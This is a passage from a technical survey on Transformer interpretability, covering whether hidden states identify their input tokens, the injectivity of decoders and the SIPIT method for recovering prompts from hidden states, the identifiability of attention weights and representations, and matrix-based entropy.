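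Maps trained on later layers transfer to earlier layers better than the reverse. A map trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12, while a map trained on layer 12 identified 94% at that layer and generally even more at earlier ones. One explanation is that the directions that still identify a word at the end of the network also do so earlier, while a map trained on layer 1 relies on some directions that later layers reuse for context. Layer 12 is unusual in that even the map trained on layer 11 transfers to it poorly. Brunner and colleagues suspect that this is due to BERT's second pretraining task, judging whether one passage follows another, which uses only one hidden state from the last layer.

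### Does the position give the word away?

The input vector $x_i$ is the sum of the word's embedding, a vector for its position, and a vector marking which of two passages it belongs to. No two words in an example share a position, so a map that recovered only the position could score 100% without identifying any words.

Brunner and colleagues reply that, according to earlier research, BERT discards much of its position information after layer 3, while the identifiability rate stays high. Stronger evidence comes from another of their experiments, in which they trained maps to recover the neighbouring tokens, up to three places to the left or right. If identification depended only on position, the next token should be nearly as easy to recover as the current one, because position 8 always follows position 7. But the neighbours were much harder to recover, especially at greater distances and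 in later layers.

Position alone therefore cannot explain the 93%, although it probably helps with repeated words. The BERT model in this experiment ignores capital letters, so the two "the"s in "The dogs near the gate bark" have the same word embedding, and their input vectors differ only by position. A stricter test would compare the guesses with the word embeddings alone, across the whole vocabulary.

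### How much of a hidden state comes from its own word?

A hidden state also takes in information from other words. Brunner and colleagues measure how much with Hidden Token Attribution, which uses gradients. They calculate how far the hidden state $e_j^l$ moves when the input vector $x_i$ changes slightly, and divide by the total for all the tokens in the input:

$$c_{i,j}^l = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_i \rVert_2}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_k \rVert_2}$$

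The median contribution of a token to its own hidden state fell from 30.6% after layer 1 to 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. Nearby tokens contributed more than distant ones at every depth, though distant tokens contributed more in later layers than in earlier ones. In the last two layers, 30% of tokens were not the largest contributor to their own hidden state. The linear map still identified 93% of tokens at the last layer, so it must have recovered many that contributed less to their hidden state than another token did.

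For example, suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is 0.1 times a number that identifies the word, and the second is 0.9 times a number that identifies its neighbour. The word contributes 10% by the formula above, but multiplying the first coordinate by ten recovers it exactly. A word's contribution measures how far the hidden state moves when the word changes. Whether a linear map can recover the word depends on whether some of that movement is in a direction that the context doesn't affect.

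### Why two prompts almost never share a hidden state

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove a much stronger result for decoders in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last-layer hidden state at the last position of a prompt $s$, in a model with parameters $\theta$. Two different prompts collide if they have the same $r$, and the map from prompts to $r$ is injective if no two prompts collide. The theorem states that if a decoder starts from random parameters and is trained for any fixed number of steps, this map is injective with probability 1.

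This may seem surprising, because parts of a Transformer do discard information. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts a vector's mean, so two vectors that differ by the same constant in every entry come out identical. But a model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length can only receive finitely many prompts. The theorem needs these prompts to stay apart, not every possible vector. The proof has four steps:

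1. Take two different prompts $s$ and $s'$ and consider the squared distance between their hidden states, $h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$. Each component of the model is real-analytic in its parameters, which means that near every point it equals a convergent power series, so $h$ is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning one with no volume. For example, $\theta^2$ and $\theta$ are equal only at 0 and 1, and a random draw from a continuous distribution has no chance of hitting either.
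2. To rule out that $h$ is zero everywhere, it is enough to find one setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts. If they differ in length or in the last token, one can switch off everything except the embeddings and positions. If they differ only earlier, one can set an attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first difference.
3. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, and finitely many sets of measure zero together still have measure zero. Random initial parameters therefore avoid all collisions with probability 1.
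4. Training could still cause collisions if a gradient step moved a whole region of parameters onto the collision set. With the loss $\theta^2/2$ and a step size of 1, for instance, every starting point lands on 0. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that for the loss of a Transformer, with step sizes between 0 and 1, the update is locally invertible except on a set of measure zero. It can stretch and bend a region, but it cannot flatten one.

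*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) had earlier proved injectivity at each layer, but only for Transformers with random weights. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result for trained models to the last-token state at every layer, if at least one setting of the parameters makes that layer injective. The proof also covers other smooth optimisers, such as Adam.

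Injectivity at every layer, for the hidden states of all positions together, follows from the injectivity of the final state. The model computes the final state from any earlier layer's states, so two prompts with identical states at layer 5 would also have identical final states.

If $X$ is the prompt and $R^l$ the full set of hidden states at layer $l$, injectivity means that the hidden states leave no uncertainty about the prompt:

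$$H(X \mid R^l) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad I(X;R^l) = H(X) \text{ at every layer}$$

With eight equally likely prompts, every layer holds exactly 3 bits about which one the model received. This is what the data-processing argument assumed, and it holds at least for decoders that compute with unlimited precision. If a probe for some property of the prompt does worse on layer 9 of such a decoder than on layer 5, the information is harder to extract from layer 9, but none of it has been lost.

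### What the theorem assumes

Each step of the proof relies on conditions that a real model may or may not meet:

- Architecture: the model is a decoder with causal attention, a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length.
- Smooth components: the activation functions must be real-analytic. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is not. ReLU(θ) and ReLU(2θ) are equal for every negative θ, so the argument about power series fails. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, and all of them use smooth functions.
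- Random start: the initial parameters come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training: the updates are ordinary gradient steps, on the full data or on batches, calculated with exact real numbers.

The last condition is the least realistic. Von Strauss points out that the proof does not cover clipping gradients, forcing parameters into a fixed range or training at low precision, all of which are common.

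Collisions are also easy to create on purpose. If two tokens have exactly the same embedding, swapping one for the other doesn't change the hidden states. Two identical position vectors can also cause a collision if the other weights suppress every other sign of position. Random initialisation makes exact matches impossible in practice, but near matches do occur. *TIDE* (2026) reports that in a LLaMA model with about 1 billion parameters, some pairs of tokens placed in the same sentence have hidden states that stay very close until the last few layers. It suggests this happens because rare tokens receive too little training to develop distinct embeddings.

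### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

Injectivity guarantees that only one prompt fits a given set of hidden states, but it doesn't provide a way to find that prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues designed an algorithm, SIPIT, that finds it from the hidden states at every position of one layer. With causal attention, the state at position $t$ depends only on the tokens up to $t$, so once SIPIT has recovered the first $t-1$ tokens, it can try each possible next token and check which one reproduces the observed state.

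Suppose the vocabulary consists of "dogs", "bark" and "sleep", and each hidden state is a single number. Someone enters "dogs bark", and the observed states are 0.8 and 1.4.

| Position | Observed | Try "dogs" | Try "bark" | Try "sleep" | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.1 | dogs |
| 2, after "dogs" | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 | bark |

This takes at most 2 × 3 = 6 trials, while checking every two-word prompt would take 9. The difference grows quickly with prompt length. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, SIPIT needs at most a million trials, while checking every prompt would take about $10^{94}$.

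The method also tolerates an error in the observed states of less than half the smallest distance between two candidates. At position 2, the closest candidates are "bark" and "sleep", which are 0.3 apart, so the method still identifies the correct token if the error is less than 0.15.

Trying tokens in random order is slow, so SIPIT uses gradients to choose which to try first. It adjusts a continuous input vector to bring the resulting hidden state closer to the observed one, then tests the tokens near that vector. Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT on GPT-2 Small, a decoder from 2019, using 100 prompts of 20 tokens each. Ten of the prompts were random sequences. SIPIT recovered every token, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took about 65 minutes, and an earlier gradient-based method, HardPrompts, recovered nothing. In a further test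 on GPT-2 with 150 prompts of 100 tokens each, SIPIT again recovered every token.

SIPIT also worked on larger models whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits to save memory. It recovered all 50 ten-token prompts exactly for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

SIPIT requires both the model's weights and the hidden states. If an attacker has both, stored or transmitted hidden states are no more private than the text. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that data-protection rules should therefore treat hidden states like text.

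### When a search fails

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a slower search on GPT-2 Small. It finishes optimising a continuous vector before testing any real tokens, whereas SIPIT tests one at every optimisation step. It then tests the tokens nearest that vector, in order of distance, and chooses the first one that reproduces the hidden state. If none does, it chooses the nearest.

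With up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates per position, the method recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5%. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the gain to the larger number of candidates, but they also doubled the number of steps. In a separate experiment with 2,000 steps and 2,000 candidates, the method recovered about 84%. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the extra steps account for about half of the improvement.

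Most of the errors involved very common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. GPT-2 gives many of these similar embeddings, so a small error in the optimised vector is enough to put it closer to a wrong token than to the right one. With the weaker settings, 417 of the 542 errors were on tokens that begin with a space, but this partly reflects how often such tokens occur, since most words in GPT-2's tokenizer begin with a space. Słowikowski and Majewski also report that names, technical terms and digits were rarely wrong. If so, the most sensitive parts of a text may be the easiest to recover.

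The method can detect its own errors. Running the model on the recovered tokens reproduces the hidden state almost exactly if the latest token is correct, but a wrong token causes a jump in the mismatch that carries over to later positions. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated mismatch is about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for successful ones.

Słowikowski and Majewski tested their method and SIPIT on the same 100 prompts. Their method recovered 96% with the stronger settings, and SIPIT recovered all of them. The hidden states therefore contained the answer for the 4% that their method missed, so those misses were failures of its search.

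### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs per model. They counted two states as colliding if they were less than $10^{-6}$ apart, and found no such pair. The smallest distances were:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
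|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The distances grow with depth, but this does not mean that later layers separate prompts better. Von Strauss found that hidden states get longer with depth in Llama and Qwen models. When he divided the distances by the hidden states' average length, the separation between the closest prompts stayed roughly constant. The distances in the table also can't be compared between models, because their hidden states may differ in length.

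In a more targeted search, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This produced about 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3 1B, again without a collision. The closest pairs they inspected from the original search were pieces of code that differed only in line breaks at the end.

They also put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages in front of "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", so that the next word was always "dog". At the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two hidden states were 6.2 apart. The hidden state therefore encodes differences between the passages that don't affect the model's top choice, although they may affect the probabilities of other words.

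These searches cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts. Von Strauss says of his own search of 100,000 texts that finding no collisions in a sample supports injectivity but cannot prove it for every prompt. The theorem applies to every prompt, but only for an idealised model, so a real model may still have collisions that a sample of ordinary text would miss.

### Does injective mean lossless?

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that hidden states are lossless, and that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". That follows if a model computes with real numbers. But Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues emphasise in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* that actual models have finite precision. Rounding can erase a very small difference between two hidden states.

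Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, identified prompts for which this is a real problem. They compare a sequence with a copy in which the last token is repeated once more. They prove that if the influence of position fades with distance, the last-token states of the two sequences become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow.

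This happens because attention takes averages. Suppose a head attends equally to every token in a string of one 0 followed by many 1s, and averages the digits. With 100 ones the average is 100/101 ≈ 0.99010, and with 101 ones it is 101/102 ≈ 0.99020. The average is different for every length, so the map from these strings to their averages is injective. But in bf16, a 16-bit number format that many language models use, both of these averages round to about 0.988. If the two strings are equally likely, rounding removes the entire 1 bit of information about which one the model received.

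Barbero and colleagues measured the effect in Gemma 7B by asking it to count the ones in a string. At a length of only about 50 digits, adding one more 1 changed the last-layer state by an amount near the limit of machine precision. With varied digits, the states converged more slowly. In a copying task, a comma after every third digit kept them well apart. These results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a positive distance but no minimum size. They explain why a search through ordinary text and code could miss the hardest cases.

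Von Strauss shows that if the two closest hidden states are a distance $m$ apart, any error smaller than $m/2$ in each state leaves all of them distinct, while a larger error can make two coincide. He then tested the effect of rounding on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. No two states coincided in the original bf16 format or at 8 bits per number, but at 4 bits 1,713 pairs did, mostly in the deeper layers.

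SIPIT's success with 4-bit models is compatible with this, because those models round only the weights. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different network that still computes its hidden states at higher precision. Rounding the hidden states themselves merges nearby values.

Hidden states can also be distinct but hard to tell apart. *You Do Not Fully Utilize Transformer's Representation Capacity* (2025) reports that the deep-layer states of similar tokens in LLaMA often fall into overlapping regions, which can happen without any two states being identical. A linear classifier that has to separate the tokens in every possible context will then make mistakes. SIPIT can still succeed because it already has the preceding tokens and compares exact states. In this report's terms, the token's identity is encoded but not extractable by that classifier with full accuracy.

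### One hidden state or all of them

The theorem covers the last hidden state alone, while SIPIT requires the states at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues leave recovery from only the last state to future work. Without the states at earlier positions, an algorithm cannot confirm each token before moving on to the next, and this step-by-step check is what makes SIPIT fast.

Finite precision also matters much more for a single state. GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers per hidden state, so at 16 bits each, a state can take at most $2^{12{,}288}$ values. The model accepts up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000, or about 15.6 bits per token, which allows roughly $2^{16{,}000}$ full-length prompts. Some of these prompts must therefore share a last-token state at 16-bit precision. Nearly all possible prompts are gibberish, so this calculation does not show that ordinary texts collide,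 and at 32 bits it no longer forces a collision. It also forces no collision when the states at all positions are available, since each additional token adds another 12,288 bits.

Many applications, such as document search, condense a whole text into a single vector, for example by averaging the hidden states. Słowikowski and Majewski describe two methods that reconstruct text from such vectors. Vec2Text trains a model to correct a guess repeatedly until its vector matches the target, and GEIA trains one to generate the text directly. Both models learn from examples what text is likely, so a good reconstruction may come partly from this training rather than from the vector. Probes have a similar problem when they learn their task from the labels, though Vec2Text can at least check a guess by computing its vector.

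### Encoders

SIPIT does not work on an encoder such as BERT, because every hidden state depends on the words after it as well as before it. An algorithm cannot test a candidate for the first position without already knowing the rest of the sentence. Słowikowski and Majewski note that the injectivity proof also does not cover encoder-only and encoder-decoder models, and call them an open question.

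Part of the proof seems to carry over to encoders if we consider the hidden states at all positions together. With attention and the feed-forward networks switched off, each hidden state depends only on its position and the word there, which is enough to distinguish any two inputs. If all of the encoder's components are real-analytic, collisions between full sets of hidden states should therefore have measure zero at initialisation. The step about training would need its own proof, because encoders are pretrained with a different loss.

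The results from BERT are still useful evidence about trained encoders, but on a narrower question. Brunner and colleagues show that a linear map can usually match a hidden state to the right word in a known sentence. They do not show that someone who had never seen the sentence could reconstruct it. The map missed 7% of tokens at the last layer, but this does not show that BERT had lost them. A more flexible map, or one that also used the states at other positions, might have found them.

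## Are attention weights and representations uniquely determined?

If a decoder is injective, its hidden states determine which prompt it received. Interpreting a model also raises the question of whether its outputs determine what happens inside it. Suppose a shopper pays 5 euros for one apple and one pear. The total doesn't determine either price, since the apple could cost 2 euros and the pear 3, or the reverse. If two apples and one pear cost 7 euros, then an apple must cost 2 euros and a pear 3. A quantity is structurally identifiable if, given the form of the model, ideal observations would determine it uniquely.

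Whether attention weights and hidden states are uniquely determined matters because people often read attention weights as a record of which words influenced which, and probes take hidden states as their input. If different attention weights would produce exactly the same output, anyone who explains the output by the observed weights needs a further reason to prefer them.

### Different weights, same output

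Brunner and colleagues call a head's attention weights identifiable if they are the only weights that give the head's output. Take three tokens whose values are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. Two different sets of weights give the same result:

$$0.3 \cdot 1 + 0.4 \cdot 2 + 0.3 \cdot 3 \;=\; 2.0 \;=\; 0.4 \cdot 1 + 0.2 \cdot 2 + 0.4 \cdot 3$$

The difference between the two sets of weights is (0.1, −0.2, 0.1), which adds 0.1 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0 to the output. All weights of the form (0.3 + t, 0.4 − 2t, 0.3 + t) give 2.0, and they stay positive for any t between −0.3 and 0.2, so the weight on the middle token could be anything between 0 and 1.

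The general proof is for a sequence of $d_s$ tokens with value vectors of length $d_v$, which is 64 in the smaller BERT. Let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the tokens' value vectors after the head's output projection, and let $a$ be the row of attention weights for one position. The head's contribution at that position is $aT$.

1. Every row of $T$ comes from a value vector with only $d_v$ numbers, so the rank of $T$ is at most $d_v$.
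2. If $d_s > d_v$, the rows of $T$ are therefore linearly dependent. The vectors $z$ with $zT = 0$ form a space of at least $d_s - d_v$ dimensions, called the left null space, and $(a+z)T = aT$ for all of them.
3. The new weights must also sum to 1, so the entries of $z$ must sum to 0. This is one more equation, which leaves at least $d_s - d_v - 1$ dimensions.
4. The new weights must not be negative. A softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a small enough step along $z$ keeps all of them positive.

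With 128 tokens and heads of size 64, each position has at least 63 independent directions in which its weights could change without affecting the output. These changes may have to be small when a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, because the other weights are close to zero and can barely decrease. In a decoder, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so this argument does not apply to the first 65 positions.

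The head still computes a single set of weights from its queries and keys. The proof shows that replacing them with the alternative weights would not change what the rest of the model computes.

### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that lies in the null space. They call the remainder effective attention:

$$a^{\perp} = a - \text{projection of } a \text{ onto the left null space of } T$$

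In the example, the remainder has to point along (1, 2, 3), so

$$a^{\perp} = \frac{a \cdot T}{\lVert T \rVert^2}\,T = \frac{2}{14}(1, 2, 3) \approx (0.14,\ 0.29,\ 0.43)$$

Both sets of weights have this same effective attention, which still gives an output of 2.0. But its entries sum to 0.86 rather than 1, and in other cases some entries are negative, so it is no longer a probability distribution.

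Brunner and colleagues compared the two kinds of attention in BERT on Wikipedia passages. The two kinds were identical for sequences of fewer than 64 tokens, as expected from the proof, and their correlation fell as the sequences grew towards 128 tokens.

Effective attention also lacked two peaks seen in BERT's raw attention, one on the separator token, which BERT's input format places at the end of each passage, and a sharp one on punctuation in layers 10 to 12. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) had found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to separators. Their gradient measurements showed that changing this attention hardly changes BERT's outputs, and they suggested that heads attend to the separator when their usual function does not apply. Tokens that collect attention in this way are now called attention sinks.

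Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, ran a larger test with BERT models trained on five language tasks. They used a classifier to sort attention maps by visual pattern. On a paraphrase task, the share of maps with vertical stripes, which mostly indicate attention to separators, fell from 31.8% to 13.0%. The share with blocks, in which words attend within their own sentence, rose from 3.4% to 25.5%. On a sentiment task, the share with stripes fell only from 17.6% to 14.6%, and the share with blocks fell slightly.

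Sun and Marasović disagree with Brunner and colleagues about the classification token, a marker at the start of the input. Brunner and colleagues examined a single head on one passage and found that the token lost its weight in effective attention. In Sun and Marasović's larger test, it kept about as much effective attention as raw attention. A third method, which multiplies each weight by its value vector and measures the length of the result, finds that the classification token and the separators both contribute little. The evidence about separators is therefore fairly solid, but the role of the classification token is unsettled.

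Even a separator's weight can affect the output when its effective attention is low. Suppose a separator has a value of 0 and a weight of 0.9, while "dogs" has a value of 10 and a weight of 0.1. The output is 1, and the effective attention is 0 on the separator and 0.1 on "dogs". If the separator's weight fell to 0.1, the weight on "dogs" would rise to 0.9 and the output to 9. The separator itself adds nothing to the output, but its weight keeps the output small by leaving less weight for "dogs".

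The raw weights in this example are identifiable, because 0.9 and 0.1 are the only weights that sum to 1 and give an output of 1. Effective attention is defined without the constraint that weights sum to 1, so here it discards information that the output determines. Brunner and colleagues mention a version that includes the constraint, which would leave these weights unchanged and turn both sets of weights in the earlier example into (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). They did not adopt it because it no longer cleanly separates the part of the weights that affects the output from the part that does not.

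### The weights must come from queries and keys

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the proof allows alternative weights that a head may be unable to compute from queries and keys. If keys have length $d_k$, the matrix of scores before the softmax has rank at most $d_k$. An alternative set of weights for the whole sequence is therefore valid only if some score matrix of rank at most $d_k$ produces it.

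They tested this on a one-layer Transformer they had trained to classify film reviews. For each review in a sample of reviews 66 to 128 tokens long, they constructed 1,000 alternative weight matrices that met all the earlier conditions. Every alternative required a score matrix of full rank, above the limit of 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

This result is weaker than it looks, because they built the alternatives from random combinations of null-space vectors. Low-rank matrices have measure zero among all matrices, so random draws would miss them even if infinitely many gave the right output. Counting free numbers is more informative. With 128 tokens, each row of weights has 127 free numbers, because it sums to 1, and the output imposes 64 equations on each row. Scores from keys of length $d_k$ leave $d_k(2d_s - 1 - d_k)$ free numbers in the whole matrix of weights:

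| Allowed weights | Free numbers | Equations from the output | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any positive weights that sum to 1 | 16,256 | 8,192 | 8,064 |
| Weights from keys of length 64 | 12,224 | 8,192 | 4,032 |
| Weights from keys of length 32 | 7,136 | 8,192 | none |

This count suggests that keys of the usual length halve the freedom for a sequence of 128 tokens but do not remove it. It is not a proof, since equations can be redundant or have several separate solutions. Bhardwaj and colleagues likewise conclude that the weights are more identifiable than the original proof implied but can still fail to be unique. The count also supports one of their remedies, shortening the keys.

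Their other remedy is to lengthen the value vectors to 512 numbers and add the heads' outputs instead of concatenating them. In a trained model with this design, the null space stayed empty for inputs of up to about 380 tokens. Neither change reduced accuracy across ten classification datasets. On film reviews, the standard design's accuracy rose from 80.3% with keys of length 64 to 88.4% with keys of length 1. These were single-layer models trained from scratch on fairly easy tasks, so the results are weak evidence about how much short keys would harm a large language model.

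The argument that different attention weights can give the same output also concerns one input at a time. A head uses the same query and key matrices for every text, and new matrices that preserve its output on one sentence would normally change its output on others. The head's outputs on all inputs may therefore constrain its attention weights much more than its output on one input does. But explaining a single prediction with a single attention map relies on weights that the output may not determine. Beyond the first layer, those weights also connect hidden states that already mix several words, even where each word remains identifiable.

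### Two models with the same predictions

Hidden states raise the same problem, since a probe's result on one language model might not carry over to another that gives the same probabilities for every text. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) prove in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that such results often carry over for the last layer.

Let $f(x)$ be the last hidden state for a text $x$, with $M$ numbers, and let $g(y)$ be the row of the readout for token $y$. The model's prediction is

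$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x) \cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x) \cdot g(y'))}$$

Now take a second model, $f'$ and $g'$, with the same predictions.

1. Divide the probability of one token by that of another, say "bark" by "barks". The sums in the denominators cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is $f(x) \cdot (g(\text{bark}) - g(\text{barks}))$. The two models agree on the ratio, so they agree on this number.
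2. Repeat this for $M$ pairs of tokens. Put the differences between readout rows into the columns of a matrix $L$ for the first model and $L'$ for the second. Then $L^{\top} f(x) = L'^{\top} f'(x)$ for every text.
3. If both matrices are invertible, $f(x) = A f'(x)$ with $A = (L^{\top})^{-1} L'^{\top}$. The matrix $A$ does not depend on the text.

The two models' hidden states therefore differ only by a fixed, invertible linear map. Step 3 requires $M$ linearly independent differences (the diversity condition), which takes at least $M + 1$ tokens. GPT-2 Small has far more tokens than that in its vocabulary.

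The proof also applies to the hidden states from which BERT predicts masked tokens, and to the decoder's last layer in an encoder-decoder model. It does not apply to the encoder's outputs, because they affect the prediction only through the decoder's nonlinear layers.

Real models never make exactly the same predictions, so Roeder and colleagues also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of one model's hidden states that correlate most strongly with linear combinations of another's. The mean correlation is 1 if the two models' hidden states are linear transformations of each other. It was much higher for the last layer than for three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, though the four models do not strictly meet its conditions, because their predictions and the lengths of their hidden states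 differ.

### Directions that do not affect the output

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) drop both the diversity condition and the requirement that hidden states have the same length. They show that if two models make the same predictions, their hidden states are still linearly related, but only in the part that affects the output, and the rest can differ in any way.

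For example, suppose hidden states have three coordinates and every row of the readout matrix has the same third entry. The third coordinate then adds the same amount to every logit, which the softmax cancels. One model could use this coordinate to mark whether a text contains a spelling mistake, while another sets it to zero. Their predictions would be identical, but a probe for spelling mistakes might succeed only on the first.

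The title refers to properties that hold in all models with the same predictions or in none of them. Linear probing is one such property, if the relevant directions all affect the output. Marconato and colleagues' definition requires a linear function of the hidden state for a text to reproduce the probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model would give after an added question, such as "Is the text written in English?" The result does not automatically cover a probe trained on linguists' labels, because the model's answers may differ from those labels.

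Directions that are parallel in one model may not be parallel in another model with the same predictions. In some models, the difference between the readout rows for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". An invertible linear map keeps these differences parallel, but components that do not affect the output can make them no longer parallel in the other model.

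### Nearly the same predictions

The theorems assume identical predictions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2025) shows that nearly identical predictions do not guarantee similar representations when closeness is measured by KL divergence. In the paper's example, two models both have a cluster of hidden states near each output label's readout row, but the clusters are arranged differently. As the readout rows get longer, both models put almost all their probability on the same label, and the small probabilities that reflect the arrangement of the clusters hardly affect the divergence. Lengthening the rows from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

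Something similar happened in two image classifiers that they trained with different random seeds. In one, the cluster for trucks lay between those for cars and ships, and in the other, between those for cars and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean correlation was only 0.55, which shows that equally good models can differ inside. However, the divergence between the two models' predictions was large, at about 1.1, so this result doesn't show that models with nearly the same predictions differ inside in practice. The hidden states also had only two dimensions, which leaves few ways to arrange ten clusters. In separate experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar hidden states.

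A later paper, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, finds a measure of closeness that does work. It is the root mean squared difference between the two models' logits, after centring them so that they sum to zero for each text. If this distance is small enough, the mean canonical correlation must be high. A small KL divergence guarantees a small logit distance only if every token has at least some minimum probability $\tau$:

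$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\text{KL}}$$

With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor multiplying the divergence is at least 23 million. The guarantee is useless unless the divergence is extremely small.

This matters for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's predictions. In an experiment on images, linear probes recovered the teacher's concepts from a student trained to match the teacher's logits, but did very badly on a student trained in the usual way, by minimising KL divergence. A probe result for a large model therefore may not hold for a smaller model distilled from it, even if the two make similar predictions.

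### Earlier layers

Most probing studies look at layers below the last, where the path to the output is nonlinear. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to these layers under an extra condition. If the layers above barely stretch or compress distances, two models with the same outputs have nearly the same hidden states, up to a rotation, reflection or shift. The error bound is proportional to $\sqrt{2L + L^2}$, where $1 + L$ bounds the distortion. A distortion of 1% gives a factor of 0.14, and one of 10% gives 0.46, so the guarantee weakens quickly. The condition is also hard to check in a real network.

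Nelson and colleagues use the terms differently from Brunner and colleagues. They call agreement between separately trained models "statistical identifiability" and use "structural identifiability" only for recovering the true factors that generated the data.

### Which measurements survive a change of coordinates?

Suppose one model's hidden states are $h$ and another's are $h' = Ah$, with $A$ invertible. If a linear probe with weights $w$ works on the first model, the weights $w' = (A^{-1})^{\top} w$ work equally well on the second, because

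$$w' \cdot h' = w^{\top} A^{-1} A h = w \cdot h$$

Every linear probe on one model has an exact counterpart on the other, so the lowest loss that linear probes can approach is the same for both. The two models therefore have the same usable information for linear probes.

Geometric measurements do not have this property. Take four hidden states, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and multiply the first coordinate by 10. Dividing the first entry of every readout row by 10 leaves all predictions unchanged. But the geometry changes:

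- Distances: (1, 1) was equally far from (1, −1) and (−1, 1), at a distance of 2. The distances are now 2 and 20.
- Angles: (1, 1) and (1, −1) were at right angles, with a cosine of 0. Their cosine is now 0.98.
- Spectrum: the variance was split equally between two directions. One direction now has 99% of it.

A rotation would have changed none of these. The following table compares the two cases:

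| Measurement | After a rotation | After any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Best loss of linear probes, without a penalty on weights | Same | Same |
| Mean canonical correlation with another model | Same | Same |
| Best penalised loss of linear probes, with a penalty on squared weights | Same | Can change |
| Distances and angles between hidden states | Same | Can change |
| Spectrum of the hidden states' covariance | Same | Can change |

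The penalty matters because stretching the first coordinate tenfold lets a probe read it with a tenth of the weight, which makes the squared penalty 100 times smaller. For the same reason, description lengths and Bayesian mutual information can change if the probe's prior stays fixed. Even a probe without a penalty can give different results if training stops early, or if there are so few examples that many boundaries separate them perfectly.

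The best measure of similarity need not ignore all linear maps. Nielsen and colleagues report that other researchers argue it should ignore only rotations and reflections, because the relative scale of different directions matters for the task and for how gradient descent proceeds. In a trained model, stretching a hidden state without adjusting the later components would usually change the output. Distances, angles and spectra are therefore real properties of a particular network, but two networks can differ in all of them and still make the same predictions.

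## What does the entropy of a set of hidden states tell us?

In many decoders, the hidden states of a text concentrate in a few directions in the middle layers and spread out again near the last layer. Researchers call this concentration "compression" and usually measure it with matrix-based entropy, which needs no labels or trained probe. But the entropy depends on the geometry of the hidden states, so it can differ between two networks that make identical predictions, and a low value does not by itself mean that a layer has lost information.

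### Turning hidden states into an entropy

Take $N$ hidden states as the rows of a matrix $Z$. The Gram matrix $K = ZZ^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every pair of states. Each of its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ is the part of the states' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing the eigenvalues by their sum gives shares that add up to 1, and matrix-based entropy is the Shannon entropy of these shares:

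$$p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}, \qquad S(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

For example, two perpendicular states of lengths 2 and 1 have eigenvalues 4 and 1. Their shares of the total are 0.8 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.50 nats, compared with a maximum of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Raising $e$ to the entropy gives the number of equally used directions that would have the same entropy, here about 1.65.

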